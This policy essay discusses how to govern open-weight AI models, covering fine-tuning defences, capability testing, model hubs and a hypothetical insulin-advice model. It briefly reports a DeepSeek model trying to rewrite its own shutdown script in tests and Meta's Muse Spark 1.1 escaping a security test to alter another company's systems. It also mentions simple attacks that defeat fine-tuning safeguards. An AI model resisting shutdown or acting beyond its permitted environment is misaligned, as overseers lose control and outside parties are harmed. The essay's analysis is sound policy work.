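Filtering training data suits narrow subjects that most users never need. It wouldn't prevent fraud, since a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fake one. A developer also can't easily filter out hacking and keep a model that helps programmers find security flaws. Only the original developer can filter, because filtering has to happen before or during the main training run.

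Attempts to make models resist fine-tuning have done worse. Developers usually simulate harmful fine-tuning during training and adjust the model until the fine-tuning fails. In work presented in 2025, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could defeat published defences of this kind. In May 2026, Kuo, Yadav and Smith reported that fine-tuning defences for open-weight models were still vulnerable to simple attacks. A defence that blocked all retraining would also stop people from adapting the model to a neglected language.

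The third measure can help a developer decide whether to publish the weights, but it doesn't protect them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that these versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high risk. They were slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that it could release the gpt-oss models.

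Before releasing a powerful open model, developers should routinely test what it can do after further training and with added tools. This is the closest they can come to a crash test. The results go out of date because people may find better ways to train or equip the same weights a year later, and the developer can't take the release back.

A developer also has to test the model in the form that users download. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, evaluated a DeepSeek model and found that it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's external filters, and in 12% with them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports this alongside a new DeepSeek policy, published on 3 December, that requires separate approvals for the online service and the downloadable weights. That is sensible, because people who download the weights don't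 get the filters, so the 40% figure is the relevant one for them.

### Whether to concentrate on hubs and redistributors

Hundreds of thousands of people modify models, but most copies pass through a few websites, and three groups that redistribute models account for over a fifth of recent downloads of new models. These organisations are few enough for a regulator to talk to. MacCarthy argues that people who want a banned model would usually have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on a large cloud company's servers, both of which are subject to American law.

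Some opponents of restrictions also see a role for companies that host models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for an end to export controls on AI but considers firms that provide access to models often the best placed to act. Khawam likewise thinks controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Supporters and opponents of restrictions could therefore agree to put duties on these companies.

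MacCarthy quotes the AI writer Tony Peng, who objects that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a ban on open-weight models would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some criminals still obtain them. The comparison with guns is weak because nobody can duplicate a gun for free. Illegal images are a better comparison because they are files, like model weights. Bans haven't eliminated these images, but they give every legitimate platform a clear duty to remove them.

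A strict ban on certain models would be harder to enforce than a ban on illegal images, because moderators can recognise an illegal image by looking at it but can learn little from a weight file without running it. The ban would also have to define the forbidden models by something other than their authors' descriptions, which are easy to change.

A more modest option is to leave most models where they are and require better information about them. A hub could ask its largest redistributors to name the original model, state whether safeguards were removed, repeat a short test after compression and pass on warnings. This would help the many people who want a reliable model and don't know how it has been modified, though it wouldn't stop a criminal. Redistributors would also have less reason to move to a site with no rules than if the hub banned them.

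Hugging Face may not be neutral about how strictly to moderate the models it hosts. Stokel-Walker notes that Nvidia has bought the company. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and according to MacCarthy it helped lead the campaign that kept those models out of the federal review. That doesn't make Nvidia's arguments wrong, but a hub that oversees itself should at least publish which models it removes and why.

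### The case for open weights

Advocates of open weights first cite the benefits to research, and DeepSeek argues in its policy that open release speeds up academic work and lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Fafuła's study of refusal removal, for example, required both the original and altered weights. Developers could instead give selected researchers special access, as MiniMax plans to do for M4's restricted abilities. But the developer would choose the researchers, and independent researchers with awkward questions may not get access.

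Privacy is a strong argument too. When Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to investigate the break-in described earlier, no outside company saw the data. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This shows the value of running a model locally, but it doesn't settle how much testing the model should have had before release, because a hospital, for example, can keep its patients' records private just as easily with a well-tested model.

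According to another article on Just Security, most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to train a frontier model and can't rely entirely on expensive closed ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, many of these users would build on Chinese models. Uren quotes a source close to the administration who says leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months, so safety arguments can also serve commercial interests.

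MacCarthy accepts that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. One of his examples is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and it would be odd if that excused the company from checking whether the new version does the same thing. But a testing rule suited to Meta could be too expensive for a university.

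The advocates' other main argument is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. They argue that withholding a model changes nothing if a fraudster can get an equally good one elsewhere. Under its policy, DeepSeek considers marginal risk by comparing each candidate for release with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models.

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single release, but it can hide a steady increase in total risk over many releases. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to hackers than the best one before it, and every developer considers 5% too small to matter. After 15 releases, the best open model is about twice as useful to hackers as the best one was before them (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). A fixed upper limit on total risk, set before the first release, would prevent this.

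A closed model may be just as capable as an open one, but its developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Uren cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, put the performance gap at about 15%. Advocates of open models can reasonably say that a ban would only delay the inevitable by a few months. But a few months may be enough to fix many of the most dangerous security flaws before attackers get an equally good tool without safeguards.

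### A model that gives insulin advice

Suppose a volunteer in Germany, whose son has type 1 diabetes, fine-tunes the 8-billion-weight model on 20,000 questions and answers from insulin forums. She uploads it for free and promises in the model card that it will help with working out doses. Within a week, a redistributor publishes a compressed copy.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models hardly affect her, because she modified the model using far less than a third of its original training compute. The purpose she gave the model is a bigger problem. According to Mayer Brown, the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in the instructions, promotional material and technical documents. The Commission's draft guidance adds that if a provider presents a system as broadly usable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as intended for those uses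 too. The Act's strict rules for AI safety components in products such as medical devices don't apply until August 2028, but medical device law already covers software meant to guide treatment.

AAPS's developers make users compile the app because of that law, but the volunteer's model is ready to use once downloaded. She could argue that her activity isn't commercial. A line saying "for education only" would help her less if the rest of the page invited people to ask how much insulin to take.

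A man asks the model for an insulin dose. His numbers are the same as in the first worked example, a glucose of 220 mg/dL with 1.8 units still on board, so the right dose is 1.2 units. The model suggests 3 units without checking for earlier insulin. At 40 mg/dL per unit, the extra 1.8 units would lower his glucose by another 72 mg/dL, to 28 instead of 100, which could kill him.

AAPS subtracts the insulin on board every time because its code requires it. The model usually asks about insulin on board, but not always. If it fails to ask once in a hundred questions and someone asks four questions a day, that person gets about 15 bad answers a year, all as fluent as the good ones. The training may also have caused a less obvious fault. Forum members mostly answer just the question they are asked, so the model may have become less likely to tell someone with vomiting and high glucose, which can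 be signs of ketoacidosis, to get medical help at once.

Many of the insulin community's habits would work here, because the users want the advice to be right. They would read a warning, install a corrected version and report a strange answer. They already have forums where someone would notice if several people had the same problem overnight. Offline copies are less of a worry than they are with a fraudster's model, since hardly anyone would knowingly keep a faulty one.

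The warning might still not reach everybody. Suppose a company puts the compressed copy into a paid app called a diabetes coach. Its customers have never heard of the volunteer and won't see the warning on her page. As a business, the company would probably be liable for an injury under the new European rules, and an app store could remove the app. But either would happen only after customers got hurt or complained.

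The volunteer could prevent the worst error by having a short program, rather than the model, calculate the insulin dose. The model would collect the numbers from the user and pass them to the program, which would subtract the insulin on board, cap the dose and give no answer if a number was missing. As with openpilot's panda, people could retrain the model without weakening the limits. She could reserve the model's name for versions that include the program, although a redistributor might still upload the weights alone.

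She also needs a set of test questions with known answers. Some should leave out the insulin on board, to check whether the model requests it. Others should give blood sugar in British units, in which 220 mg/dL is 12.2 mmol/L. A model that misread 12.2 as mg/dL would treat the man's blood sugar as dangerously low and tell him to eat sugar. If she published these questions with the model, the redistributor could run them on the compressed copy before uploading it, and the company could run them before selling its app.
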